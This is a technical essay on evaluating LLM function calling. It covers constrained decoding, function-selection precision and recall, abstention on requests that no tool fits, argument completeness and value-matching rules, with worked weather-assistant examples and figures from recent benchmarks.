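The more serious objection is that a forced format might damage the content. The most alarming result comes from an experiment in which *The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) tested a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on 200 calendar calls. The model got 91.5% of the calls right when the prompt only requested JSON, but 48.0% when an engine enforced the schema. Every call was schema-valid in both conditions, so neither parse rate nor schema validity would show the difference. Almost all the extra errors were in the length of the meeting. In one case the user wanted 30 minutes and the model wrote 180, which a real calendar would accept.

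However, blocking invalid tokens cannot be the whole explanation. The unconstrained calls were already valid, so an engine that blocked only invalid text should have produced nearly the same calls. Something else must have differed. For example, the prompt may have been worded differently, or the engine may have required one order of fields when the schema allows several. Ray attributes results like this to the whole system of model, prompt, engine and schema. In his broader test of three small models on five kinds of puzzle, constraints lowered the accuracy of two models and raised that of the third.

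*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) separated the effect of asking for a format from the effect of enforcing it. On questions in maths, science and logic, asking for a format lowered the scores of six open models by an average of 3.9 points, and enforcing it lowered them by about 1.6 more. Letting the models answer freely and convert their answers afterwards recovered most of the loss. Asking for a format barely lowered the scores of three recent commercial models.

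Nguyen and colleagues, however, prove that constraints cannot make a correct answer less likely, because at each step the engine divides the probability of an allowed token by the total probability of all allowed tokens, which is at most 1. In the example above, `get_weather` stays at 30%. In their experiments, models given the same prompt and format did as well or better with constraints. The gains were largest, up to 17.4%, when the constraint contained information about the answer, such as its exact number of letters. Geng and colleagues had found smaller gains, of up to about four points, on three reasoning tasks.

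The proof makes three assumptions, and most of the disagreement is about whether they hold in practice. One is that an answer counts as correct only in the required format. Geng and colleagues give the example of a model that would otherwise write "89,000" where the format allows only digits. The engine blocks the comma, and the model might continue to "890000". A strict scorer would have rejected "89,000" anyway, so the constraint does not lower the score. But a scorer that removes commas would have accepted "89,000", so there the constraint has turned a right answer into a wrong one.

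Another assumption is that the model does the same reasoning in both conditions. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) reports that GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on hard maths problems fell to 10% when the interface forced it to answer with a function call. In that condition, the model wrote only the arguments, with no working before them. With a general request for valid JSON, accuracy fell by nine points, which was not statistically significant. Most function calls need much less reasoning than competition maths, but working out a date from "a week on Tuesday" needs some.

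The proof also assumes that the grammar allows the correct answer, which is easy to get wrong when the correct answer is to call no function. A grammar that requires at least one call makes abstention impossible, and a grammar that permits abstention can still make it rarer. *Repair, Not Improvement* (Janghoon Lee, 2026) tested three small models in English and Korean on 200 requests that one of ten listed tools could handle and 200 matching requests that none could. The grammar allowed the ten tool names and "None". Compared with free writing, the constrained models chose the right tool more often, but in four of the six combinations of model and language they correctly abstained less often, by 29.5 points in the worst case.

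A grammar also determines where the output ends, and Janghoon Lee measured this effect separately by stopping the free output after one line. For the smallest model in Korean, stopping early lowered abstention accuracy by 20.0 points and restricting the output to valid names raised it by 19.5, so comparing only free and grammar-constrained output would have shown almost no effect. Across the study, the restriction turned 698 wrong responses into correct abstentions. Most of this gain was in readability, since 545 of those responses had no readable answer before.

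For function calls, the blocking itself seems to do little harm if the model can reason first and the grammar allows it to decline. But Nguyen and colleagues tested only simple formats, and none of these studies tested large tool schemas on requests that need a lot of reasoning. Scores from different models can therefore be compared fairly only if all the models run with constraints or all run without them.

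### What the score is still good for

JSON validity works well as a first check. A program cannot run an output that it cannot read, so a low validity rate is a real fault, but it is usually easy to fix by asking the model again, repairing the text or switching on constraints. Ray points out that retrying after a parsing failure does nothing for a wrong call in valid JSON, so he also reports the share of outputs that fit the schema but are wrong. In his puzzle test, constraints raised validity from 61.5% to 100.0% and this share from 49.5% to 88.9%. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) likewise measures both value accuracy and schema compliance.

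The score is also a useful test of models that run without constraints, especially small ones. In the study by Kavathekar and colleagues, DeepSeek-Coder, a 1.3-billion-parameter model, produced parsable output on 7.34% of 5,000 tasks with instructions alone, 89.38% with three examples in the prompt, and 99.44% after fine-tuning. Three of the five models stayed below 1% in every condition. The score becomes uninformative near 100%. Two fine-tuned models produced parsable output 99.44% and 99.62% of the time, but at least 15% of their outputs did not completely match the reference calls.

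A model that reliably produces valid JSON can stop doing so when the way it is run changes. Kavathekar and colleagues compressed the fine-tuned DeepSeek-Coder and ran it on a phone-type device with 100 of the same tasks. Its parse rate fell from 99.44% to 41%, and that of the other successful model, Phi-3-mini, fell from 99.62% to 39%. The smaller sample cannot explain so large a drop, but the cause is unclear because the software changed along with the compression. The parse rate can also reveal differences between services that host the same open model, provided that output constraints are off. If a service applies them by default, a rate near 100% is due to the grammar engine and gives almost no information about the model.

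## Whether the right functions were chosen

A readable call can still go to the wrong function, so the function selection score compares the function names in an output with those in the reference calls. Output (d) gets full marks despite its wrong date because the score ignores the arguments. This is reasonable, since other scores cover them. The score has several versions, which treat the missing Lyon forecast in (b) and the unnecessary flight search in (e) differently.

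### Recall over a set of names

Kavathekar and colleagues call their version Function Selection Performance:

- Function Selection Performance = reference function names that also appear in the output ÷ reference function names

The formula computes recall over sets of function names, so repeated names count once. The reference for the weather request has three calls but only two distinct names, `get_weather` and `create_reminder`.

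Output (e) calls every function the assistant has. It scores 1.0 because it contains both names and the formula has no term for extra functions. A model that called every available function on every request would score 1.0 on all tasks that need a call. Output (b) also scores 1.0, because the Paris forecast alone puts `get_weather` in the set.

In the study, the two successful fine-tuned models scored 0.992 and 0.994 on function selection, but only 81% and 83% of their outputs fully matched the reference. Wrong arguments probably explain much of the gap. Missing second calls and needless extra calls, which the formula does not penalize, may explain some of it. The scores therefore show only that the models rarely left out a needed function altogether, not that they chose the right functions 99% of the time.

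### Precision, F1 and repeated names

Extra functions lower precision. Output (e) names three functions, two of which the task needs, so its precision is 2/3 and its F1 is 0.80. If a model called all ten available functions when the task needed one, recall would still be 1, but precision would be 0.10 and F1 0.18. Invented names also lower precision, unless a repair program like HobbyLM's has already replaced them with real ones. *ToolSearcher* (2026), which trains a model to select tools from large collections, reports precision, recall, F1 and the share of exact matches.

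None of this helps with (b), because both of its names are correct. To detect the missing forecast, the scorer has to count repeated names. For each name, the number of matches is the smaller of its count in the output and its count in the reference. Output (b) then has two matches for three reference calls, so its recall is 2/3.

| Output | Recall (set) | Precision (set) | F1 (set) | Recall (repeats counted) | Precision (repeats counted) | F1 (repeats counted) |
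|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a), (c), (d) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| (b) Lyon missing | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| (e) extra flight search | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.86 |

The table assumes a parser that can separate the calls in (a) from the prose. Output (e) has a precision of 2/3 over distinct function names and 3/4 over calls, because the second weather call adds another match. Either figure is valid, but a benchmark should make clear which one it uses.

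Counting repeats works only if each call can be matched at most once. *ARCHER* (2026), which trains small models to reason with a calculator, counts a required call as made if any call in the output matches it. Because its matches also depend on the quantities, the operation and the position, one call is unlikely to match two required calls. If a scorer applied the same rule to names alone, the single `get_weather` in (b) would match both reference forecasts, and recall would return to 1.

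Even with repeats counted, comparing only function names would give full marks to a model that fetched the Paris forecast twice when it should have fetched one for Paris and one for Lyon. It also does not measure the order of the calls or whether one depends on another.

Another problem is that precision penalizes every extra call equally. In *OverAct* (2026), which counts every call beyond a minimal set as excess, people judged whether the user would have wanted the extra actions. They rated 71.2% as unwanted, 17.0% as neutral and 11.8% as wanted. Extra calls were least often unwanted when the request was vague, as it was in 45 of the 100 episodes sampled. So the penalty is usually fair for precise requests, like the one about Paris and Lyon.

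Some evaluations penalize extra calls less. *ToolTurns* (2026) distinguishes redundant calls, sensible attempts that failed, and necessary retries, and does not penalize the sensible attempts. *Agent Seer* (2026) records tool overuse but leaves it out of the total score.

### When the right answer is no call

Suppose the user asks the weather assistant to book a restaurant. None of its functions can do this, so the reference contains no calls. Under the convention that 0/0 counts as 1, recall is 1 whether the model makes no call or calls all three functions. *ARCHER* replaces a zero denominator with 1, so a model that correctly makes no call gets 0 for both precision and recall, the same as a complete failure.

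Benchmarks therefore often have a separate category for requests that no available function fits, and score each answer as right or wrong. The Berkeley leaderboard calls this category "irrelevance". According to the *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025), which evaluates a Polish language model on this benchmark, the model may explain that no function applies or just reply in text. In another category, "relevance", any relevant call is enough, even if its arguments are wrong.

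*Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents* reports results on the 240 irrelevance tasks for one small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, fine-tuned separately on three datasets. The three versions made wrong calls on 17, 11 and 6 tasks, so they abstained correctly on 92.9%, 95.4% and 97.5%. Without fine-tuning, the model abstained correctly on 1.3%. Each time a fine-tuned version made an error, it called a function that resembled the request. For example, one version called `lawsuit_search` when asked to find out about traffic laws in Texas.

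The version with 17 wrong calls had the best overall score, 85.2%, against 77.8% and 77.1% for the others. This is possible because only 240 of the 1,240 tasks required abstention. A model that never called a function would score 100% on those 240 tasks and 19% overall. Abstention accuracy therefore has to be considered together with the score on tasks that need calls.

Larger models are not necessarily better at abstaining from calls. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) found that top models averaged 80.2% on the Berkeley irrelevance tests, and that error rates among open models reached 37.5%. The small fine-tuned models did better, although the two studies may have used different prompts. Training on examples that require no call probably matters more here than general ability.

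The score also depends on which unsuitable functions the test offers. *Do LLMs Know Tool Irrelevance?* (2026) points out that benchmarks typically pair a request with randomly chosen functions, whose parameters rarely fit it. A model can then abstain because it has no values to fill in, rather than because the function does the wrong thing. A harder test pairs a request for PlayStation games with a function that looks up Nintendo Switch games. In an example from *T-Lens* (2026), Gemma-3-4B used a body-mass-index tool to calculate the area of a triangle. A model may likewise call the flight search in (e) because the request mentions two cities and a date.

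Precision and recall can also be computed for the decision to call a function at all. *ASA* (2026) reports both on 1,600 requests, only some of which need a tool. An output counts as a call if it contains the marker that opens one, whatever follows. *ASA* also reports the false-positive rate, the share of requests needing no tool on which the model called one.

A model that correctly avoids calling a function may still not give a useful reply. *When Tools Get in the Way* (2026) asked six models 500 questions that they could answer without help, with and without access to a related but unnecessary tool. Offering the tool lowered the share of questions answered from 98.2% to 63.5%. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite fell from 99.4% to 23.4%, although it called the tool in only 7.8% of trials. A score that only checked whether the model avoided the call would give it about 92%. *AgentAbstain* (2026) defines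 abstaining more strictly for tasks that the available tools cannot do. The model must acknowledge that they cannot do the task, and claiming to have finished does not count as abstaining.

Whether a tool is necessary can also depend on the model, since a model that knows a fact does not need to search for it. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) therefore runs each task without the tool, with the tool required, and with the model free to choose. If a model does better with the tool required than without it, calling the tool was the right decision for that model. This method avoids a fixed label for whether a task needs the tool, but it takes three runs per task and works only if the results can be scored.

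### Hits, misses and false activations

*PluginEval* combines both kinds of request in a benchmark of 3,000 Chinese-language queries, of which 2,500 need calls and 500 are designed to trigger a wrong one. A query that needs calls is a hit only if the model calls every required tool with the right arguments. Otherwise it is a failure, usually recorded as a missed call or a wrong argument. On the other 500 queries, a false activation is a call to the one tool that the query was written to trigger by mistake, or to any tool if none is needed.

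| Model | Hits | Missed calls | Wrong arguments | False activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 67.6% | 14.0% | 18.5% | 29.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65.0% | 17.7% | 17.4% | 18.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 62.9% | 18.3% | 18.8% | 28.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | 54.8% | 24.3% | 20.9% | 24.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 49.2% | 33.7% | 17.1% | 33.2% |

The false activations are a share of the 500 queries, and the other columns are shares of the 2,500. *PluginEval* calls the hit rate "recall", but the hit rate is much stricter than recall over function names because the arguments must also be right. It still ignores needless calls on these queries, so (e) would be a hit.

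GPT-5.4 had the most missed calls and the most false activations. A general tendency to call tools too rarely or too often would raise one rate and lower the other, so the model seems to have trouble recognizing which requests need a tool. Of the two leading models, Claude missed fewer calls and Gemini made fewer false activations.

Overall accuracy, 68.2% for Claude and 67.8% for Gemini, depends on the benchmark's mix of queries. If each model's error rates stayed the same, Gemini would overtake Claude if more than a fifth of the queries required abstention, and would lead 73% to 69% if half did.

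The difficulty of the queries matters even more. *PluginEval* rates a no-call query by running a fixed reference model on it several times, and calls it hard if that model fails every time. On an easier version of the benchmark, with half as large a share of hard queries, GPT-5.4's false activation rate was 4.2%, the lowest of the five instead of the highest. Halving the share of hard queries could at most halve the rate, but the rate fell by more than that, so the no-call queries must also have differed in other ways. The comparison shows that false activation rates are sensitive to the choice of queries, but not how much of the drop is due to difficulty.

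A language model sorted the errors in this benchmark, and three people checked a sample. All three confirmed the 50 missed calls and 50 false activations, but they confirmed only 88% to 93% of the wrong arguments. So errors in function choice are easier to label reliably, if the reference is right.

### Over-calling in longer conversations

In a conversation, a model should sometimes ask a question before calling a function. If the user says "remind me to pack an umbrella" without giving a time, the model should ask for one. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration is the Bottleneck*, tested 26 models on the Berkeley leaderboard's multi-turn tasks. In 200 conversations, the user leaves out a required argument, and the model should ask for it. In another 200, a needed function is missing at first, and the model should say so. The missing argument or function arrives in the next turn.

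The leaderboard scores these conversations with a state-based check and skips turns for which the reference has no calls. Zhao and colleagues added Gold Action Recall, the share of conversations in which the model gives the right kind of response (calling, asking, refusing or confirming) at least once. If passing a task required the right kind of response, the pass rate could never exceed Gold Action Recall.

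xLAM-2-70b, a model specialized in tool calls, had the highest overall pass rate, 77.5%. When an argument was missing, it passed 74.5% of the conversations but asked for the argument in only 8.5%. When a function was missing, it passed 76.5% and refused in 17.0%. Gemini 3 Pro asked in 85.0% of the conversations with a missing argument but passed only 39.5%, because it made mistakes elsewhere. Ranking the models by pass rate would hide that Gemini was much better at asking for missing arguments.

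Gold Action Recall is a rough measure. It credits the right kind of response at any point in the conversation, and it detects questions and refusals from typical phrases, so it can miss unusual wording. On tasks that need a call, any call counts, and every model scored at least 77%. But a separate count by turn, for seven families of models, showed the same pattern. Zhao and colleagues also had two language-model raters examine 78 conversations in which the smaller xLAM-2-8b failed to refuse. In 92.3% of them, xLAM-2-8b had called the missing function.

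Some of these premature calls do damage. In one conversation, the model placed a share order with a function it had not been offered, then placed it again when the function became available, leaving a duplicate order. Other premature calls have no lasting effect and the task passes. *Asking Earns Nothing* (2026) found that in 16.4% of the should-ask tasks GPT-5.4 passed, it had attempted a state-changing call before it had the necessary information. The figure for a small Gemma model was 45.1%. In the setup that *Critical-State RL* (2026) used, the leaderboard's evaluator penalized extra calls that write data but not extra calls that only read it, so it would not penalize the needless flight search in (e).

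### When more than one function would do

So far each task has had one correct set of functions. Suppose the assistant also had `get_forecast`, from another weather service. A model that used it for both cities and then set the reminder would do everything the user asked, but only one of the three function names it called would match the reference, giving an F1 of 0.33.

Benchmarks that merge several collections of tools often give no credit when a tool from one collection can answer a request from another. *Retrieval Models Aren't Tool-Savvy* (2025), which builds such a benchmark, acknowledges this problem but argues that people usually choose only the most suitable of several similar tools, and that the original answer is the most suitable. That is plausible when the tools differ in quality or coverage, but not when they are interchangeable, as two weather services can be. *Tool Retrievers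 Are Underestimated* (2026) objects that scoring against a single stored answer rewards systems for fitting the annotation, and adds equivalent combinations of tools to the reference.

*ETOM* (2025) instead groups interchangeable tools into "equal function sets" and accepts any member. A language model compares tools in pairs, and a program merges the pairs it judged equivalent into groups. Merging can group tools that are not interchangeable. If A can replace B and B can replace C, all three end up together even if A cannot replace C. Further checks against real requests, some of them by people, reduced the groups to 95 reliable sets. A scorer can give all members of a set the same name. If it also counts repeats, a model that calls both weather services for Paris still loses precision.

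A benchmark can also remove alternative functions that could answer the same request. For its training examples, the data-diversity study found functions similar to each request, asked a language model which of them could plausibly answer it, and removed those. The remaining functions are related but wrong, so there is one correct choice. However, the examples no longer include the near-duplicates that a real assistant may have to choose between.

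### How many functions are on offer

A function selection score means little without the number of functions the model had to choose from. In the weather example, a model that called each of the three functions once would have an F1 of 0.80 over the set of function names. If 58 functions were available and the model called each of them once, its F1 would be 0.07. If only one function is available and the task needs it, every model that makes a valid call scores 1, so the score measures only whether the model made a call.

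When there are many functions, a retrieval program often chooses a shortlist for the model. *The 99% Success Paradox* (2026) uses an example with 58 tools, about four of which suit the task. A shortlist of 20 chosen at random would contain at least one suitable tool 83% of the time, so a retrieval program with a 90% success rate would be only slightly better than chance.

The model also cannot properly choose a function that is missing from its shortlist. *AgentWeave* (2026) therefore recommends reporting the shortlist's recall separately from the model's choice, along with the share of tasks for which the shortlist contains every needed function. For the weather request, a shortlist with `get_weather` but not `create_reminder` has a recall of one half, even though the model cannot complete the task.

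Shorter lists of tools can make it easier for a model to choose the right one. In *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the right tool 93.1% of the time when the length of the list varied with the request, and 87.1% when the list always had five tools. The gap was larger, 76.8% against 60.9%, when the correct tool was in the list but the retrieval program had ranked another tool first.

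The similarity of the available functions can matter more than their number. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) studied how accurately models choose from growing libraries of skills, which are packaged instructions for a task, and identified confusable skills as the main cause of declining accuracy. *ToolChoiceConfusion* (2026) tests models with several kinds of wrong tool. Some are near-duplicates, such as `search_emails` and `search_email_ids`. Some do a related job, such as creating an event when the user wants to change one. Others are premature, such as updating an event before the model knows its identifier, or come from unrelated fields, such as finance. Ninety unrelated tools may be easier to choose from than three near-duplicates, so two benchmarks with the same number of functions can differ greatly in difficulty.

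## Whether the argument names are complete

A call to the right function can still fail if it lacks a required argument. To measure this, Kavathekar and colleagues use the Argument Completeness Score, which is the F1 between the argument names in the model's call and those in the reference call, ignoring the values. The overall score averages this F1 over all functions that appear in both the output and the reference, across all tasks.

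In output (c), both weather calls have `city` and `date` but not `unit`, so each has a precision of 1, a recall of 2/3 and an F1 of 0.8. The reminder has all its argument names and scores 1. The average is 0.867 over the three calls and 0.9 over the two distinct function names. The published definition does not specify which average to use. It treats function names as a set, which suggests 0.9, but it is written for one set of argument names per function and has no rule for a function that the model calls twice.

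The missing rule matters more when the two calls differ. Suppose a model includes `unit` in the Paris call and omits it from the Lyon call. The weather function scores 1 if the scorer merges the names from both calls, 0.9 if it averages the calls, and 0.8 if it keeps only the last call.

Only output (c), which is harmless, loses points. The other four score 1, provided that the parser can read (a), because the score doesn't account for the missing Lyon call in (b), the wrong date in (d), or the flight search in (e).

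### Which call to compare with which

When a task calls one function several times, a scorer that compares individual calls needs a rule for pairing the model's calls with the reference calls. Three rules are common:

- **By order:** the scorer compares the model's first call with the first reference call, its second with the second, and so on.
- **Greedy search:** the scorer goes through the reference calls in turn and pairs each with the first unused call that fits.
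- **Best match:** the scorer considers all the calls together and chooses the pairing with the most matches or the highest total similarity.

Suppose the user wants the Paris forecast, the same forecast in Fahrenheit, and the Lyon forecast. The reference has these three calls in this order and gives a unit only for the Fahrenheit call. The model writes the same calls, but in the order Paris in Fahrenheit, Lyon, Paris.

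Whether a call fits depends on the matcher. Arora, Avaiya and colleagues (2026), in *AuditKIT*, describe an evaluation library with a "subset" mode, in which a call fits if it contains every argument of the reference call with the same value. Extra arguments are allowed, so the Fahrenheit call also fits the plain Paris reference. With this matcher, the three rules produce these pairs, with the F1 of the argument names for each pair that fits:

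| Reference call | By order | Greedy search | Best match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | Paris in Fahrenheit: 0.80 | Paris in Fahrenheit: 0.80 | Paris: 1.00 |
| Paris in Fahrenheit | Lyon: does not fit | No unused call fits | Paris in Fahrenheit: 1.00 |
| Lyon | Paris: does not fit | Lyon: 1.00 | Lyon: 1.00 |
| Average over pairs that fit | 0.80 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

The model made no mistake, but only the best match gives it full marks. Greedy search matches the Fahrenheit call to the plain Paris reference, and the remaining Paris call lacks the unit that the Fahrenheit reference needs. When a best-match algorithm finds no free call for the Fahrenheit reference, it checks whether the plain Paris reference could match a different call. Here the other Paris call fits, so the algorithm reassigns the plain reference to it and frees the Fahrenheit call.

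Greedy matching works correctly if the matcher requires identical calls, because two calls that fit the same reference are then interchangeable. It can make mistakes when the matcher accepts several forms of a call. Arora and colleagues reviewed the scoring code of eight evaluation tools and found that the Berkeley leaderboard, DeepEval and agentevals pair calls greedily, while RAGAS sorts the calls and compares them as sets. Greedy mistakes are probably rare, because they require two overlapping calls to one function in the same task. However, a single mistake would fail the whole task on the Berkeley leaderboard's parallel tasks, which are scored all or nothing.

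A yes-or-no matcher can't show which reference a faulty call was meant to match. *ComplexFuncBench* (Zhong, Du and colleagues, 2025), which tests chains of travel-booking calls, therefore pairs calls with references by similarity. A small language model turns the text of each call into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and an algorithm finds the pairing with the highest total similarity. The scorer then checks whether the paired calls are equivalent. This method can pair a call for "NY" with a reference for "New York". However, calls for the same city's forecast on consecutive days have almost the same text, so an error elsewhere in a call could lead to the wrong pairing.

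The name and value scores also have to use the same pairing of calls. A scorer that paired calls by argument names alone might compare the Paris call with the Lyon reference. This would not change the name score, but the value score would count a city error that the model did not make.

### What the reference has and what the function needs

The Argument Completeness Score treats the names in the reference as the names that a call should have. This is only partly true, because some of them may be optional, and a call may properly include optional names that the reference leaves out. The four Paris calls below have the same F1, although they differ greatly in how well they would work:

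| Names in the reference | Names in the call | Result | F1 | Required names present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| city, date, unit | city, date | Same forecast, because the unit defaults to Celsius | 0.80 | 2 of 2 |
| city, date | city, date, unit (Celsius) | Same forecast | 0.80 | 2 of 2 |
| city, date, unit | city, unit | Invalid, because the date is missing | 0.80 | 1 of 2 |
| city, date | city, date, country | Depends on how the program treats unknown names | 0.80 | 2 of 2 |

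The last column compares the call with the schema's `required` list, as *RGFC* does. This distinguishes the call without a date from the two harmless ones. It also detects a missing required argument however many arguments the function has. F1 does not, because an invalid call that omits one required name from a reference with ten argument names still scores 0.95.

Checking only for required names misses some errors, however. If the user asks for Fahrenheit and the model omits `unit`, the call has every required name but returns the forecast in Celsius, the default. A comparison with the reference catches this error, because a reference for that request includes `unit`. A better score would count an omitted name as missing if the schema requires it or the reference gives it a value other than the default. It would count a name as invented only if the schema does not define it, and would leave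 added optional arguments to a check of their values.

Zhong and colleagues' scorer first checks that a call includes every required parameter, and only then compares it with the reference, using a matcher that accepts an omitted default if the function returns the same result. Under this more lenient test, missing parameters made up 11.0% of GLM-4-Long's errors and a smaller share for the other three models that the researchers analysed. Wrong values made up a much larger share for all four.

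The difference between undefined and unnecessary arguments has affected published results. In a study of web requests, Maninger and colleagues tried adding the relevant parts of each service's documentation to the prompt. When the model already had the address and method, this reduced the share of requests with undefined arguments by 60% on the synthetic tasks. But the share of correct requests did not improve, because most models also added more optional arguments that the task did not call for. One was `opt_pretty`, a debugging option that makes replies from the project-management service Asana easier for people to read. Every Asana request accepts it, so it appeared throughout the documentation, and models used it often. A request with `opt_pretty` can still do what the user asked, but it does not match the reference.

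Adding documentation to constrained decoding is a cleaner test because the constraints already block undefined names and force the model to include the required ones. On the same tasks, the documentation lowered the share of correct requests by an average of 14% compared with constraints alone. The most likely explanation is that the model added unnecessary optional arguments.

### Missing and invented names in HammerBench

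F1 combines missing and invented argument names into one number, although the two errors have different causes and remedies. A model omits names when it overlooks something in the request and invents them when it fills in information it should have left out. *HammerBench* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) reports the two rates separately for assistants on mobile phones.

The benchmark covers 60 categories of app functions. Language models wrote descriptions of the tools, and people reviewed them and kept 1,063. The 6,531 single requests are of three kinds:

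- 2,116 complete requests, which state every value the call needs
- 3,240 incomplete requests, which state only a few of the values
- 1,175 indirect requests, which refer to information stored elsewhere, such as "the license plate number mentioned in my notepad", and come with the text of the note

The incomplete requests reflect how people write to their phones. In the user logs that Wang and colleagues examined, 76% of requests had fewer than ten tokens. Under the prompt, the model must write an empty string for any value the user has not given, and must never ask for it. An invented parameter is therefore often a real one that the model had no basis for filling in. For "Help me find a mail", one model searched for the keyword "mail" and set the maximum number of results to 10.

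Wang and colleagues define the two rates only in words. Their figures fit a simple formula, in which each rate is a share of the calls that name the right function. For five of the ten models, the rates were:

| Model | Complete: invented | Complete: missing | Incomplete: invented | Incomplete: missing | Indirect: invented | Indirect: missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.2% | 10.6% | 7.6% | 4.5% | 2.8% | 29.1% |
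| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 7.7% | 8.2% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 25.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 2.0% | 3.9% | 16.3% | 1.7% | 5.6% | 12.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.2% | 3.4% | 40.7% | 1.8% | 9.9% | 8.5% |
| Ministral-8B | 0.4% | 4.2% | 54.2% | 2.6% | 11.9% | 6.7% |

These models date from 2024, so their error rates are a poor guide to those of current models, but the pattern shows why the two rates should be reported separately. GPT-4o's main error changed from leaving names out on complete requests to inventing them on incomplete ones, yet the sum of its two rates barely changed, from 10.8% to 12.1%. Ministral-8B invented almost no parameters when the user supplied every value but invented them in more than half of its calls when the user did not, a weakness that a benchmark with only complete requests would not have revealed.

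HammerBench also has conversations in which the user supplies the missing values over several turns. At every turn the model writes a call with the values given so far, which Wang and colleagues call a snapshot. A program can then compare the snapshot with the function's definition to work out what to ask next. From the first snapshot to the last, the rate of invented names fell for all ten models. The rate of missing names rose for nine of them, because the last call has more values to include. For Llama-3.1-8B, the invented rate fell from 36.8% to 15.2% and the missing rate rose from 1.6% to 22.1%.

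The assistant's questions can also lead it to invent information. ToolACE-8B, a model trained for tool calls, invented names in 47.8% of its calls when the assistant asked for several values at once and the user answered only one question, and in 28.1% when the assistant asked for one value at a time. GPT-4o's rate was about 9% in both cases. In one example, the assistant asked for an airline passenger's name and ID number, the user gave only the name, and the model made up the ID number 123456789.

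Across all the tests, Qwen2.5-72B had the highest accuracy at 71.5%, followed by GPT-4o at 71.4% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 70.3%. Language models wrote the requests, and Wang and colleagues estimate, from checks that included a sample of 100, that more than 95% are usable. Up to 5% of the requests may therefore be faulty, and the three scores differ by only 1.2 percentage points, so their order means little.

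### What the score leaves out

The Argument Completeness Score leaves out calls to wrong functions, so a model's average can rise when it chooses the wrong function more often. Suppose one model chooses the right function on only 10 of 100 single-call tasks and gets every name right on those 10. It scores 1. Another model chooses the right function on all 100 tasks but omits one of three names on 20 of them, and it scores 0.96. HammerBench's rates have the same limitation if they cover only calls to the right function. On incomplete requests, Ministral-8B chose the right function 75.0% of the time and GPT-4o 88.9%, so their rates would describe different sets of requests. The Argument Completeness Score and HammerBench's rates should both be reported with the function selection score.

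A high average can also hide many faulty calls. The two successful fine-tuned models in the study by Kavathekar and colleagues scored 0.966 and 0.970. If every faulty call omitted one name out of three, as in (c), a score of 0.970 would mean that 15% of the calls were faulty. The average does not show whether those calls omitted a harmless default or a required date.

Finally, a call can include every argument name even when all its values are wrong. For example, a call to `get_weather` with empty strings for the city and the date scores 1 and also passes the check against the required list.

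## Whether the argument values are right

A weather call with a city and a date is useless if the date is wrong. Argument value accuracy is the share of correctly named arguments whose values match the reference. Kavathekar and colleagues call their version Argument Value Correctness and calculate it for each function that appears in both the output and the reference:

- Argument Value Correctness = correctly named arguments with matching values ÷ correctly named arguments

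They then average the results over all these functions and all tasks.

In output (d), both weather calls have the right city and unit but the wrong date, so each scores 2/3. The reminder scores 1, so the average over the three calls is 0.778. The weather calls get credit for the city and unit even though these are no use to the user without the right date. A wrong date lowers the score less when the reference has more arguments. If neither the reference nor the output included `unit`, each weather call would score 1/2, and (d) would score 0.667.

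Output (c) scores 1.0 because the formula skips any argument that the model left out. This is fair when the missing unit defaults to the right value. But if the user had asked for Fahrenheit, a model that wrote "celsius" would score 2/3 on each weather call, while a model that left out the unit would score 1, even though the program returns Celsius in both cases. A scorer can avoid this by filling in the schema's defaults before it compares the values. The missing unit then counts as "celsius", which is right for the original request and wrong for the Fahrenheit one.

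The formula also divides zero by zero when a call has no correctly named arguments. This happens both when a function takes no arguments, so an empty call is correct, and when a model invents every argument name. The published definition has no rule for either case.

In the study, the models scored lower on argument values than on function names or argument names. The two successful fine-tuned models scored 0.907 and 0.917 on values, compared with about 0.97 on argument names and 0.99 on function selection. DeepSeek-Coder, given three examples in the prompt and no fine-tuning, scored 0.840 on argument names and 0.681 on values.

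The definition counts a value as correct "if the values match" without defining a match, so two researchers could apply the same formula to the same outputs and report different scores.

### When two values count as the same

Matchers range from a plain comparison of text to a language model that judges meaning. Each method fixes some errors of a stricter one and adds errors of its own:

| How the matcher compares values | A case it gets right | A case it gets wrong |
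|---|---|---|
| As text | Rejects "2026-05-21" for "2026-05-12" | Rejects `0.60` for `0.6` |
| By type | Accepts `0.60` for `0.6` | Rejects "IL" for "Illinois" |
| Against a list of accepted values | Accepts "IL" if the list includes it | Rejects a correct form that nobody listed |
| By similarity, above a threshold | Accepts "Take an umbrella" for "Pack an umbrella" | May accept "Do not pack an umbrella" |
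| With a language model as judge | Accepts a correct form that nobody listed | May accept a value that is slightly wrong |

Comparing calls as text is too crude. In one item from Inspect Evals' *BFCL*, a partial copy of the Berkeley leaderboard for another testing framework, the user asks for the odds of exactly five sixes in 20 rolls of a die with a 60% chance of a six on each roll. The reference is `calc_binomial_probability(n=20, k=5, p=0.6)`. A model that writes `p=0.60`, or puts `k` before `n`, has made the same call with different text.

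Type-aware comparison parses the call and then compares numbers as numbers, but it needs several further rules. Python, for example, treats `True` and `1` as equal, so a scorer that uses Python's ordinary equality test would accept `1` where the function expects `True`. The scorer also needs a rule for whether the string "20" matches the number 20. The two would look the same to a user, but a function that does arithmetic with the value might fail if it receives the string.

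Types do not help with names and abbreviations, so some benchmarks store several accepted values for each argument. The Berkeley leaderboard keeps them in a separate folder named "possible_answer", according to NVIDIA's *BFCL Evaluation Type*, a guide to running the benchmark. A list works well for a US state, which has few common spellings, but badly for the text of a reminder, which can be worded in too many ways to list. In CallNavi, Song and colleagues put a placeholder in the reference where a text has no single right answer or a value depends on an earlier call. This avoids rejecting correct values but leaves those values unchecked.

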